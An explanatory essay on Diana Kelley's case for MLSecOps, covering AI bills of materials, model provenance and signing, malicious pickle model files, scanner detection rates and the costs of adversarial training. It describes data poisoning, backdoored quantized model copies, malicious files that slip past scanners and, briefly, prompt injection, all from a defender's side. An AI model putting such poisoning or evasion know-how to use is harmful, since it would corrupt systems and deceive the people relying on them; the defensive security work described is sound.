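# Diana Kelley's case for MLSecOps, the practice of securing machine learning throughout its lifecycle

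## What Diana Kelley means by MLSecOps

Machine learning security operations, or MLSecOps, is the practice of building security into every phase of the machine learning (ML) lifecycle, from data collection through model training and deployment to monitoring and retraining. The term refers to protecting ML systems, not to using ML in a security operations centre to catch intruders. In *EP224 Protecting the Learning Machines* (2025), an episode of Google's Cloud Security Podcast, the hosts raised this confusion with their guest, Diana Kelley.

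Kelley is a security executive who has promoted MLSecOps since 2023. Her biography at the SANS Institute, a security training body, lists earlier posts as cybersecurity chief technology officer at Microsoft, global executive security adviser at IBM Security and general manager at Symantec. She then became chief information security officer (CISO, the executive responsible for an organisation's security) at Protect AI, a Seattle AI security company, which announced the appointment of a CISO in June 2023 (Protect AI, 2023). Palo Alto Networks (2025), a much larger security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. On 4 August, *Noma Security Strengthens Leadership Team with Key Appointments* (2025) reported her move to Noma, another AI security company, again as CISO. HumanX's *Diana Kelley*, a speaker page for a conference in September 2026, still lists her in that post.

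### From DevOps to MLSecOps

When a bank wants to flag fraudulent card payments, its data scientists gather past payments, label the ones that proved fraudulent, and set some records aside for testing. They train a model on the rest to score each new payment. Engineers save the trained model to a file, put it behind an interface that the payment system can call, and watch the results. When fraudsters change their habits and the scores become less accurate, the team trains a new version on newer payments. This loop is the ML lifecycle, and the tools and automated steps that move data and models through it are the ML pipeline.

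MLOps is the practice of running the machine learning lifecycle reliably. *MLOps Overview* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes it as repeatable processes for building, deploying and monitoring models, which involve managing the data and software as well as the model itself. An ordinary software pipeline moves code from development through testing to production, while an ML pipeline tends to have separate flows for data and models. A new version in ML is usually a whole new model, whereas software teams more often edit the existing program.

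The automation in MLOps comes from DevOps, which brought software developers and operations staff together so that companies could release software faster and more often. Security teams, which had usually inspected the product at the end of development, struggled to keep up. DevSecOps addressed this by applying security controls from the beginning of development and throughout it. A DevSecOps team might scan code for flaws whenever a developer submits it, check outside libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities, and block a release that fails.

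### The argument from data

Kelley makes her case most directly in *MLSecOps*, a column for the trade publication SC Media that Protect AI's *Posts by Diana Kelley* dates to 8 January 2025. She begins with how MLOps differs from DevOps. Conventional software changes when a developer changes it, whereas ML teams retrain their models as new data comes in. The data therefore shapes the product along with the code, and an attacker who can tamper with the data can corrupt the model, which is usually called data poisoning. She also warns that an attacker could reverse-engineer a model and steal the intellectual property in it. She argues that traditional software security cannot fully deal with such threats, so organisations must add AI-specific tools and activities to their existing practices. She wants security to be part of the whole ML pipeline, as DevSecOps made it part of the whole of software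 development.

Security checks made for code can miss an attack on training data. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025), an attacker subtly alters thousands of a spam filter's training examples, and the filter gradually learns to block legitimate mail and let malicious mail through. The training code has not changed, so a code scanner finds nothing wrong. The filter may do well on standard tests and fail only in the situations the attacker targeted.

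Kelley's claim that models undergo constant retraining is the weak point in her account. She also writes that ML helps systems "improve autonomously", which suggests that a model keeps learning from whatever data passes through it. The Cloud Security Alliance instead describes retraining as a distinct event, started by a person or an automatic trigger when performance drops or the data shifts. It adds that teams update large language models less often than older kinds of model. Kelley's argument still holds with this correction, and is probably stronger. Retraining gives an attacker more chances, but any model that learns from data is exposed, and one trained once on tainted data is as compromised as one retrained every week. And if retraining is a distinct event that ends in a new model, teams have a natural point at which to check the data and the model before release.

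Hyrum Anderson, a specialist in attacks on ML, had made the underlying point more sharply in Robust Intelligence's *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023). A model's weights are numbers produced by training, not written by a person, so even a careful reading does not easily reveal a flaw. If someone does find one, Anderson wrote, there are no lines of code to correct. By this reasoning, the case for checking early is stronger for models than for code because models are much harder to repair.

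Kelley bases her definition of MLSecOps on the comparison with software, writing that it "ensures that security gets baked into every phase of the AI/ML lifecycle". The threats that concern her include malicious code hidden in saved model files, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with outside components, and prompt injection (text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its intended ones). To counter them, she proposes securing the pipeline, scanning models, monitoring their behaviour for anomalies and assessing suppliers. She also calls for a change of culture and tells CISOs to audit their AI and ML systems first, then set controls on data handling, development and deployment, and keep training their staff.

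Kelley's definition specifies when a team should think about security, but not what the team should be able to show at the end. The Cloud Security Alliance defines the same practice by what it protects: the confidentiality, integrity, availability and traceability of the data, the software and the model. Applying the four properties to the three assets gives twelve fairly concrete questions, such as whether anyone has altered the training set, whether an outsider can copy the model by querying it often enough, and which data went into the version now running. The first three properties are the traditional goals of information security, and traceability is close to Kelley's own concern with the history of models. The two definitions are compatible, though the second is easier to audit against. It is little more than a framework so far, since the Alliance's overview explicitly leaves recommendations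 to later papers.

### Five categories, and an older name

Kelley divided MLSecOps into five categories in TechNewsWorld's *How To Secure AI With MLSecOps*, published a month before the column. The table compares them with the account Ian Swanson, Protect AI's co-founder and chief executive, gave in 2023.

| Category | What Kelley puts in it | Swanson's emphasis in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Vetting and monitoring outside data, pre-trained models and tools | Visibility: knowing what went into a model |
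| Model provenance | A record of how a model came about, its data and its changes, including an AI bill of materials | Auditability: who built the model, and how |
| Governance, risk and compliance | Oversight, regulatory duties, audits of high-risk models for bias | The use and impact of a model, as well as rules |
| Trusted AI | Transparency, explainability, fairness, continuous monitoring | Ethics and bias; important but hard to pin down |
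| Adversarial machine learning | Attacks that deceive models through their inputs, and defences such as training on hostile examples | Somewhat further off, until chatbots made it practical |

Kelley did not devise the list. Protect AI (2023) used the same five headings on 30 March 2023, when it launched the MLSecOps Community, an online group. That was more than two months before the company announced a CISO. Swanson then went through the headings one by one in Snyk's podcast episode *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*. Kelley keeps his order and his comparison with SolarWinds, the 2020 incident in which attackers planted malicious code in widely used IT management software.

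Kelley and Swanson argue differently for a separate practice. Swanson relied heavily on drift, in which a model starts giving wrong answers because the world no longer matches its training data, whereas software tends to keep working while its requirements stay the same. Drift does distinguish models from other software, but it is a reliability problem that needs no attacker. Kelley's column focuses on deliberate tampering, which is a better basis for a security argument. They also disagree about adversarial ML, the study of attacks that manipulate a model through its data or inputs and of defences against them. Swanson thought many such attacks were impractical outside the laboratory, and pointed out that limiting how often outsiders can query a model would prevent a good deal of model theft. Kelley considers adversarial ML a crucial category for anyone building models. Part of this disagreement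 comes from when each was writing, since Swanson already expected prompt injection to make the subject far more practical.

The term MLSecOps is older than Protect AI's campaign for it. Neelou (2022), in *Introducing MLSecOps*, claimed to have coined it in 2017. Anderson's article repeats the claim, but Anderson had organised a hacking competition with Neelou, so the article is hardly independent confirmation. There is firmer evidence from 2022, when the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data had an MLSecOps Working Group with a meeting listed for 8 September and members from IBM, Microsoft, General Motors and VMware, among others. Adversa AI's *MLSecOps* (2022) dates Neelou's talk to 1 December.

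Neelou's slides also contain the analogy Kelley relies on, in their subtitle "DevSecOps for Software 2.0". They lay out a pipeline of six stages (plan, collect, build, validate, deploy, monitor) and list three controls for each, such as a risk register at the planning stage and data sanitisation during collection. This is closer to "security in every phase" than the five categories are, because the categories are organised by subject, so the reader has to work out which stage each belongs to. The name, the analogy and the five category headings were all in use before Kelley wrote about them. Her own contribution is mostly to explain these ideas to fellow CISOs and tell them where to start.

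### How she promotes it

Kelley has done much of that work as one of several hosts of Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast*. On 24 October 2023 she and a colleague interviewed Alexander Titus, the founder of the In Vivo Group, about "violet teaming" in AI. On 6 February 2024 she spoke with Omar Khawaja of the data company Databricks about its framework for AI risk, and on 3 July with Chris Van Pelt, co-founder of the MLOps company Weights & Biases, about security culture in development teams. Her guest on 1 October was Caleb Sima, who chaired the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative. In a later episode, *Agentic AI*, she discussed the security of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Other people hosted several episodes often associated with the term MLSecOps, including one of 29 February 2024 on its people, processes and tools. The views guests express on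 the show are their own.

Kelley has also discussed MLSecOps on other organisations' platforms. Rempe (2024), in *SECtember.ai Global*, announced her talk "Building AI Security In: MLSecOps in Practice" for a Cloud Security Alliance event. The alliance is therefore an outside source on MLSecOps, but one with ties to her. She was a guest on Google's podcast on 12 May 2025, answering questions about what a CISO should do first and whether the usual methods of security testing can be adapted to models. The episode notes refer listeners to a LinkedIn course on categorising attacks and failures in AI. Protect AI's blog lists eight articles by her between January 2024 and June 2025.

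### Is it a separate discipline?

Since 2023 Kelley has worked for companies that sell what she recommends. When Protect AI announced her as its new CISO, it described customers protecting themselves "by adopting MLSecOps with Protect AI solutions". Noma's chief executive called her new role there customer-facing in Digital IT News' *Noma Security Adds Proven Leaders to Executive Team*. A sceptic may reasonably suspect that MLSecOps is ordinary security under a name that creates a market.

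A fair amount of evidence supports the suspicion. In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) reviewed writing by researchers and practitioners and identified 15 risks and 27 recommended practices. Most were familiar from the rest of cybersecurity, including risks such as malicious insiders and unauthorised access to data, and remedies such as encryption, isolated networks and giving each user only the access the job requires. The review also found no generally accepted definition of MLSecOps. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on ML pipelines, cites the ShadowRay incident of September 2023, in which attackers seized computing resources, as a sign of how severe the danger has become. That incident also supports the suspicion, because the underlying fault was weak authentication, a traditional security failing.

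Swanson, a supporter of MLSecOps, said that the field did not necessarily need new solutions and should connect ML to the standards that companies already follow. On 28 November 2023, the MLSecOps Podcast featured Drew Farris and Edward Raff of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, whose paper is titled *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (Evans, 2025) builds on existing open-source tools for software security.

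The best reply comes from the same review, in which Calefato and colleagues, academics at the University of Bari, concluded that some risks are unique to ML. They named data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive data from a model's predictions. They added that familiar risks now also affect training sets and models, so practices written for databases and servers need to be extended to cover them. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further, arguing in its article that ML security is not just traditional security under a new name. It says the threats call for fundamentally different defences, because a compromised model can make millions of wrong decisions while appearing to work normally. This is hard to reconcile with the alliance's own overview, where it says the core principles for securing infrastructure, platforms and software still apply.

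The Bari review draws on only 13 sources, just one of them an academic paper. It counts the risks people write about, not how often attacks happen or what they cost. One of the few definitions it found came from the website of Protect AI's own community. Swanson gave nearly the same definition on the podcast, and it also appears almost word for word in *Jack of More Trades* (2024), an article from ISC2, a professional body for security staff, so the vendor's wording had become close to standard within about eighteen months.

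None of this makes the claim false, and people with no stake in Protect AI were making it earlier. The evidence supports treating MLSecOps as a speciality within security, with a few new kinds of attack and a larger number of old controls that someone has to apply to new assets. ISC2's article treats it in much that way. After a joke about yet another abbreviation, it reports on a session in which Natalia Semenova, a security architect at Nvidia, introduced MLSecOps to people who already worked in DevSecOps. Kelley's wording fits this modest reading, since she asks organisations to enhance their current practices. The objection applies more strongly to Neelou, whose closing slides declare that traditional cybersecurity solutions do not help.

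### Does fairness belong in security?

The fourth category raises a different difficulty, because security ordinarily assumes an adversary and a model can be unfair without one. A lending model could treat one group of applicants worse than another even if the company protected it perfectly from attack. Security engineers also have no special training in deciding which of several notions of fairness a lender should satisfy.

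Guy Podjarny, the host of Snyk's podcast, asked Swanson whether companies place trusted AI under their security organisation. Swanson answered that ML leaders were responsible for it, working with legal and compliance staff, and that legal teams were becoming more involved. He did not assign it to security, although he had presented it as a pillar of MLSecOps. Kelley is vaguer about who is responsible. She writes that trusted AI "complements broader practices" in the framework, and that continuous monitoring supports fairness, accuracy and vigilance against attack.

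Monitoring is the strongest reason to keep the category. A team watching a model's decisions for bias will look at much the same records as a team watching for tampering, and an attacker who poisons training data could make a model discriminate on purpose. Explanations also help, because without them staff may mistake the effects of an attack for natural drift in the data. Podjarny's argument was that companies such as Meta and TikTok had ended up organising AI and trust work together, partly, he thought, because both involve thinking about adversaries and unintended consequences.

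These are reasons for the teams to share tools and talk to each other, but they don't make fairness a security property. The Linux Foundation's arrangement in 2022 seems about right: the MLSecOps group met monthly, alternating with a Trusted AI Committee, and each had its own chair. Calefato and colleagues do list ethical guidelines among the recommended practices, but they base this on two sources, one of which is again Protect AI's community site. The Cloud Security Alliance's four properties don't include fairness. Kelley doesn't mention it in her SC Media column, where she defines MLSecOps and argues for it, and her argument would be the same if she dropped the fourth category.

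## Recording where data and models come from

Kelley wants organisations to record the provenance of every model they use, meaning its origin, data and later changes. She argues in TechNewsWorld that security staff can use this history to follow changes, monitor access and guard against unauthorised alterations, including those by insiders. She singles out models that teams download from public sites such as Hugging Face, since these may introduce vulnerabilities.

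Part of this history belongs in what Kelley calls an AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM. The idea comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a common library, a company with SBOMs can look up which of its programs use that library. Kelley's AI-BOM covers details of the ML pipeline, model and data dependencies, licence risks, the training data and its origins, and "known or unknown vulnerabilities". An AI-BOM can't list flaws that nobody has found, but its inventory of components helps when they are discovered later.

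### Governance and compliance

Kelley also calls the AI-BOM a key document for governance, risk and compliance because "one cannot secure what one does not know exists". She expects it to help a company comply with regulations and deal with risks before they cause harm.

The regular bias audits Kelley wants for high-risk models are separate from the inventory. An AI-BOM for a lending model can identify the version in use and the data behind it, but an auditor still has to compare the model's decisions across groups of applicants. The inventory mainly keeps the auditor from examining a version other than the one that made the disputed decisions.

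The legal case for an AI-BOM is reasonable but indirect. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation of a system's software components, training methods, datasets and data provenance. The Act does not require an AI-BOM, but a company that keeps one will already have much of this material. They also cite the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and the outside components in it, and they think such a rule could easily extend to data and models.

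### Data as part of the supply chain

Kelley discussed the place of data in these inventories with Omar Khawaja, a vice president of security at Databricks, in the February 2024 episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, *Risk Management and Enhanced Security Practices for AI Systems*. The podcast's *Season 2 Finale* includes the exchange. Khawaja said that data is the raw material of a model, as code is of an application, so a company should care where its data comes from as well as where it gets its models. Kelley replied that organisations were used to inventorying software, and perhaps models, but now had to do the same for data by tracking and auditing where it came from and who had trained with it.

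Khawaja then described data poisoning as a supply chain attack, a connection he said he had made only recently. A company that treats training data as part of its supply chain can apply controls it already uses for software, such as vetting suppliers, tracking versions and checking that a file is the one the supplier sent.

Khawaja said so few companies had such records because security teams had treated asset management as something that pleased auditors, and had put patching, authentication and logging first. He thought AI had made it a necessity, mainly because teams need it to work out why a model has started producing bad results. Someone may have poisoned the new training data, the data may be of poor quality, or the fault may have nothing to do with the data. A team that doesn't know which data went into the model can't tell these causes apart.

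In *MLSecOps Culture*, a July 2024 episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, co-host Kelley asked Chris Van Pelt of Weights & Biases why security should be part of the ML lifecycle. He answered that engineers produce a large file of numbers, and that the only way to have any security is to understand how they built it. He wanted "in essence like a manifest" of the training data, the code and the hyperparameters, which are the settings a team chooses for training.

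That claim is too strong. A company can restrict access to a model file, scan it for malicious code and test its behaviour without knowing anything about its training data. But it can't find out why the model went wrong without that knowledge. Van Pelt also had a commercial interest in the answer, since he described this kind of tracking as a core selling point of his company's product.

### A worked example

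In this hypothetical example, a bank replaces version 4.1 of its fraud-detection model with version 4.2 on 3 March 2026. Over the next two weeks, customers report far more fraudulent gift-card purchases that the model missed. The table below shows the bank's AI-BOM entries for both versions. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The hashes are shortened here.

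| Entry | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of training | 2 February 2026 | 2 March 2026 |
| Hash of model file | 3fa8…c210 | 9c41…e07b |
| Training code | Release 2.8 | Release 2.8 |
| Hash of settings file | 60bd…17e5 | 60bd…17e5 |
| Main library | Version 2.1, open-source licence, no known vulnerabilities | The same |
| Training data | Batches 1 to 17 | Batches 1 to 18 |
| Source of batch 18 | Not used | Disputes team, 26 February |
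| Hash of batch 18 on receipt | Not used | 5d20…91ac |
| Hash of batch 18 at training | Not used | e7b3…44f8 |

The team first computes the hash of the model file now running. The hash matches the entry for version 4.2, so nobody has altered or swapped the file since the bank recorded it. Versions 4.1 and 4.2 used the same code, settings and library, which leaves the data. Version 4.2 used one batch that version 4.1 did not, and the two hashes for that batch differ, so the batch file changed between 26 February and 2 March.

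The storage system's access log lists one change to the file in that period, made on 28 February from a data-cleaning script's account. The team compares the file with a backup of the original and finds 1,900 fraudulent gift-card payments relabelled as legitimate. To confirm the cause, the team retrains the model with the original batch and tests it on recent frauds. The retrained model catches gift-card fraud about as well as version 4.1 did.

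The AI-BOM narrowed the search to one file and four days, but it could not show whether an attacker had taken over the script's account or a programmer had made a mistake. The team also needed an access log and a backup, which are not normally part of an AI-BOM. Such an attack is realistic. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force security team showing that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data through widely used platforms, including Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI.

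The record would have been much less useful if the disputes team had mislabelled the payments before sending them. The two hashes for batch 18 would have matched, and every entry in the AI-BOM would have been correct. The team could still have found the batch, because it was the only new ingredient, but nothing in the record would have marked it as faulty.

### What a record cannot show

Provenance records show where data came from, so a company can refuse data from sources it has no reason to trust. If it discovers that a batch is harmful, it can also find every model that used it. The records can't show that a new batch is safe, because data from a known and trusted source can still be harmful. A company can't rely on inspecting the content either, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass content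 screening.

The record may also be false. The organisation that made a model usually writes its record, and may make mistakes or leave out something embarrassing. An insider who can change the training data may also be able to change its recorded hash, if the bank keeps both in the same place. In the example, the mismatch was informative only because the script could not change the hash taken on receipt.

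Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security*, a project description, explains that teams can reliably capture many details of training data and model lineage only while building or training the model. This supports Kelley's view that security has to start early, but it also means that a company downloading a finished model depends on what someone else chose to record.

Developers often record very little about where their data and models come from, or keep it to themselves. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They recommend recording each gap as a "known unknown". A buyer can then ask the supplier about it or decide not to use the model for sensitive work.

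### Formats and the state of the records

Kelley describes what an AI-BOM should contain without specifying fields, and others have since tried to specify them. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published about fifty "minimum elements" for AI. These cover most of Kelley's list, with fields for a model's producer, version, hash and licence, for the origin and processing of each dataset, and for links to known vulnerabilities. They include a place to describe access controls, but they have no place for a history of who had access and no dedicated field for bias audit results.

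The G7 elements are voluntary, although the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that they could help companies meet some duties under the AI Act. Friedman and Leiserson doubt that a voluntary list can serve as a minimum, and they consider some of its fields too open-ended. Their own proposal separates what companies can record consistently now, such as names, versions, hashes, licences and direct suppliers, from what remains difficult. The facts most important to Kelley's argument about data are among the difficult ones: a dataset's original sources, the earlier datasets it derives from and how it was cleaned or filtered.

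*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the most detailed guidance on data. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards body OASIS. The paper recommends a manifest for training, validation and fine-tuning data that lists each source's exact version, place of origin, hashes, contents and usage statistics, along with every transformation applied before training. It says developers of large language models should also protect the record of how much each source contributes to training, because an attacker who changed the proportions could bias a model without altering any of the data. It also recommends tamper-evident logs of access to stored models, similar to the access monitoring Kelley calls for. The paper is much more specific than Kelley's article, and an engineer could more easily work from it.

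Many publishers provide only part of this information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate AI-BOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scored the AI-BOMs for completeness out of 100. The average was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. All the AI-BOMs had names and version numbers, and 73% had a licence, but only 39% had any information about datasets, 17% described technical limitations and 10% assessed safety risks. Nearly all contained a description, but only 211 had one that went beyond placeholder text.

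The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every AI-BOM, and it is hard to believe that no publisher of a popular model had written down what it was for. Since the researchers generated the AI-BOMs themselves, the figures don't measure how many organisations keep them. The evidence on that is anecdotal. Friedman and Leiserson mention several companies selling AI-BOM services, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to use AI-BOMs internally.

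### What a signature adds

Digital signatures partly address the problem of false records. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating ML files, describes Sigstore, a signing system that ties a signature to the signer's verified identity and records it in a log that others consult when they check the file. The Open Source Security Foundation has adapted this approach to models, using a signature that covers the hashes of the files in a model's folder. Anyone who checks the signature can confirm who signed the model and that the files haven't changed since. Signing an AI-BOM gives the same assurance about the document, but doesn't show that its contents are true.

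Publishers have moved faster than users to adopt model signing. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but checking the signatures when a company downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures before a model starts, but only in deployments that staff have labelled for it.

A developer's signature usually covers only the original model file, but people who run language models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save space. A third party has usually made that copy. If the third party signs it, the signature shows who made the copy but not that it is faithful to the original, so a dishonest third party could validly sign a copy containing a backdoor.

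One solution is to remake the copy from the original and compare the two files byte for byte. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in August 2026 and found that none gave an outsider enough information to do this. No repository recorded details of the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and the file format has no field for them. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system.

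The gap looks fairly easy to narrow. The researchers supplied two missing details for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. An AI-BOM should therefore record how a model was converted after training, which Kelley's list does not mention. An exact match would only show that the copy was faithful, so if someone had poisoned the original model, the copy would be poisoned too.

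## Checking models and securing the pipeline

A bank building a fraud detector may download a model and train it further on its own payment data. Each stage of the ML lifecycle introduces something new, such as the model or the data, and Kelley recommends checks for each stage. She covers the early stages in her TechNewsWorld article and the later ones in *A CISO's guide to securing AI models*, published by Help Net Security in March 2025.

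### Intake: files that run code

Downloaded models and the software libraries they need are the first things to enter the pipeline. Kelley tells teams to verify the origin and integrity of outside components, assess their suppliers and scan the models. Her main example of a threat is the model serialization attack, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file.

A trained model exists in a computer's memory as linked objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. To share it, a developer serializes it, which means turning those objects into a file that other people's software can use to rebuild them. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. These instructions can import and call functions, which is sometimes necessary for legitimate models, but an attacker can use the same feature to run operating system commands. The commands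 may run as soon as someone loads the file, with that person's access to data and passwords, and the model may then work normally.

Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF reduce the risk because they hold weights and descriptive data in a fixed layout, with no instructions to carry out. Many publishers, but not all, have moved to them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. It found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

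Refusing pickle files is probably the easiest improvement a company can make when screening incoming models, but it leaves gaps. A working model needs code that defines its layers as well as weights, and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that code from an unverified source brings back the same danger. They also tested two methods of loading complete models, both presented by their developers as safer than pickle, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a crafted file run code. Three were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular ML library, which has since patched them. After these reports, Google's security team said it would no longer treat that mode as a security boundary. No file format can show whether the weights were trained on poisoned data.

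### What scanners find

A scanner reads a model file before anyone loads it. It identifies the functions the file's instructions would call and compares them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, works mainly from a list of dangerous functions. Protect AI's commercial product, Guardian, checks models on their way into a company and stops the download of any it flags, according to Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024).

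Protect AI launched Guardian in January 2024 with figures from its scan of models on Hugging Face. The company's *Taking Security at Face Value* reported that, of over 400,000 models scanned, 3,354 used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Only some of the 3,354 were attacks, though Axios described all of them as having malicious code. One of the attacks downloaded a program from outside and ran it.

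The later, larger figures need the same caution. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The company says Guardian treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. This rule is defensible for deciding which models to allow, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many attacks there are.

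Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, came closer to measuring attacks. They loaded and ran each model in an isolated environment and recorded its calls to the operating system, such as calls to read a password file and then send data to an outside address. They tested 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found that 41 were malicious. All 41 were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. Ali and Case identified two of them as real-world malware. One, built to give an attacker remote control of the user's computer, had 108 downloads in three days.

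They also ran four file scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each malicious model found. The table shows the detection rates for the 41 malicious models alongside results from Qin and colleagues, who used a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan.

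| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models detected | Benchmark files it could not scan | Harmless benchmark files flagged | Malicious benchmark files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 1.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 80% | 1.1% | 99.5% | 1.2% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner managed to scan, which makes ModelScan's results look better. The first column is unfair to all three scanners, because Ali and Case's own tool picked out the 41 models and so could not have missed any. On an older set of 84 malicious files, ModelScan caught 75 and their tool caught 47. Many of the files their tool missed were demonstrations that did no harm when run, but running a model also can't expose code that waits for a particular date or input. Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

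File scanners make many of their errors because a function's name doesn't reveal its purpose. Some popular image-recognition models are rebuilt with a function that is also useful in attacks, so a scanner that flags the function raises false alarms and one that ignores it may miss an attack. The scanner that Qin and colleagues built traces how a file would use each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge the purpose. It missed no malicious files in the benchmark and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. When they used a different language model, the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations.

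A clean scan lowers the risk of loading a model but does not eliminate it. Digregorio and colleagues showed that files exploiting the flaws they found could get past the scanners on Hugging Face. A cautious team will still first load an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

### Training, and whether to harden the model

Data and training code enter the pipeline next. In TechNadu's *Three Controls To Curb Shadow AI, Impact of Indirect Prompt Injection*, an interview from her time at Noma, Kelley recommends "validation gates" that check the source and history of data before training. She also recommends checksums, which have the same strengths and limits as the hashes in an AI-BOM, and red teaming, in which testers attack the model.

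In her TechNewsWorld article, Kelley also tells developers to use adversarial training and stress testing. In adversarial training, a team makes small changes to inputs until they fool the model, then labels those inputs correctly and trains the model on them to make it robust, meaning hard to fool with such changes. The bank's team might use fraudulent payments altered slightly to look ordinary.

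Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not build robust models. Training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model. The robust model is also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it doesn't use weak patterns that help prediction but that an attacker could exploit.

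They compare the costs with a simple model. An ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a fraction *p* of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust model is less accurate by *z*, but does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*

which simplifies to *z* = *pA*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, and that ignores the extra cost of training it.

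The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtains a loan may move the money out of reach, making the loss orders of magnitude greater than that from an ordinary mistake. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes *z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*). With *k* at only 10, the bank could accept a robust model with 86.3% accuracy. Kelley's advice may therefore well be worth following for fraud detection, but probably not for a model that sorts a company's internal documents.

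Raff and colleagues think evasion, the use of inputs designed to fool a model, is realistic even for outsiders who can only submit inputs and see the answers. But they suggest cheaper defences, such as making users register with a credit card, auditing random decisions, and retraining often enough that an attack stops working. They consider robust models, which are built to resist such inputs, most useful when a breach has already exposed the model or when customers receive a copy of it. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could obtain and take apart. A company that builds on a public model is partly exposed in the same way because attackers can practise on the same starting weights, although attacks based on incomplete knowledge succeed much less often.

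Later evidence is mixed. Raff and colleagues thought that stealing a model by querying it made little sense, because a rival could more easily build its own. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites an allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar by repeatedly querying OpenAI's models. If that is true, copying can be worth the effort. The 41 malicious models found in 2026 don't show whether attackers also manipulate models' predictions, because Ali and Case looked only for harmful actions on the computer.

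Stress testing is much easier to justify than adversarial training because it costs far less and doesn't reduce accuracy. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend examining a system as an attacker would. It makes sense for most companies to test first, and to pay for a robust model only if the tests reveal a costly weakness that simpler controls can't fix.

### Packaging and deployment

During packaging, the team bundles the saved model with its libraries and settings. Kelley calls this the final checkpoint before production. She wants teams to test the model, document its dependencies, check that it meets legal requirements and sign it.

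Someone with access to the build system could also add malicious code to the bank's own model. On The MLSecOps Podcast, Chris King recommended scanning models before they move to another system. The bank has to scan the model before signing it, or it may sign the malicious code along with the model.

For deployment, Kelley recommends "policies as code", security rules that software enforces automatically, according to Help Net Security. A rule might block an unsigned model, or restore the previous version when a model starts handling data unusually. Such rules only cover problems that someone anticipated, and restoring an older version doesn't help if that version is compromised too. False alarms also matter more when the response is automatic. At the rate Ali and Case found, a rule that blocked every flagged model would stop about 70 harmless models for each malicious one, and staff would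 probably get used to overriding it.

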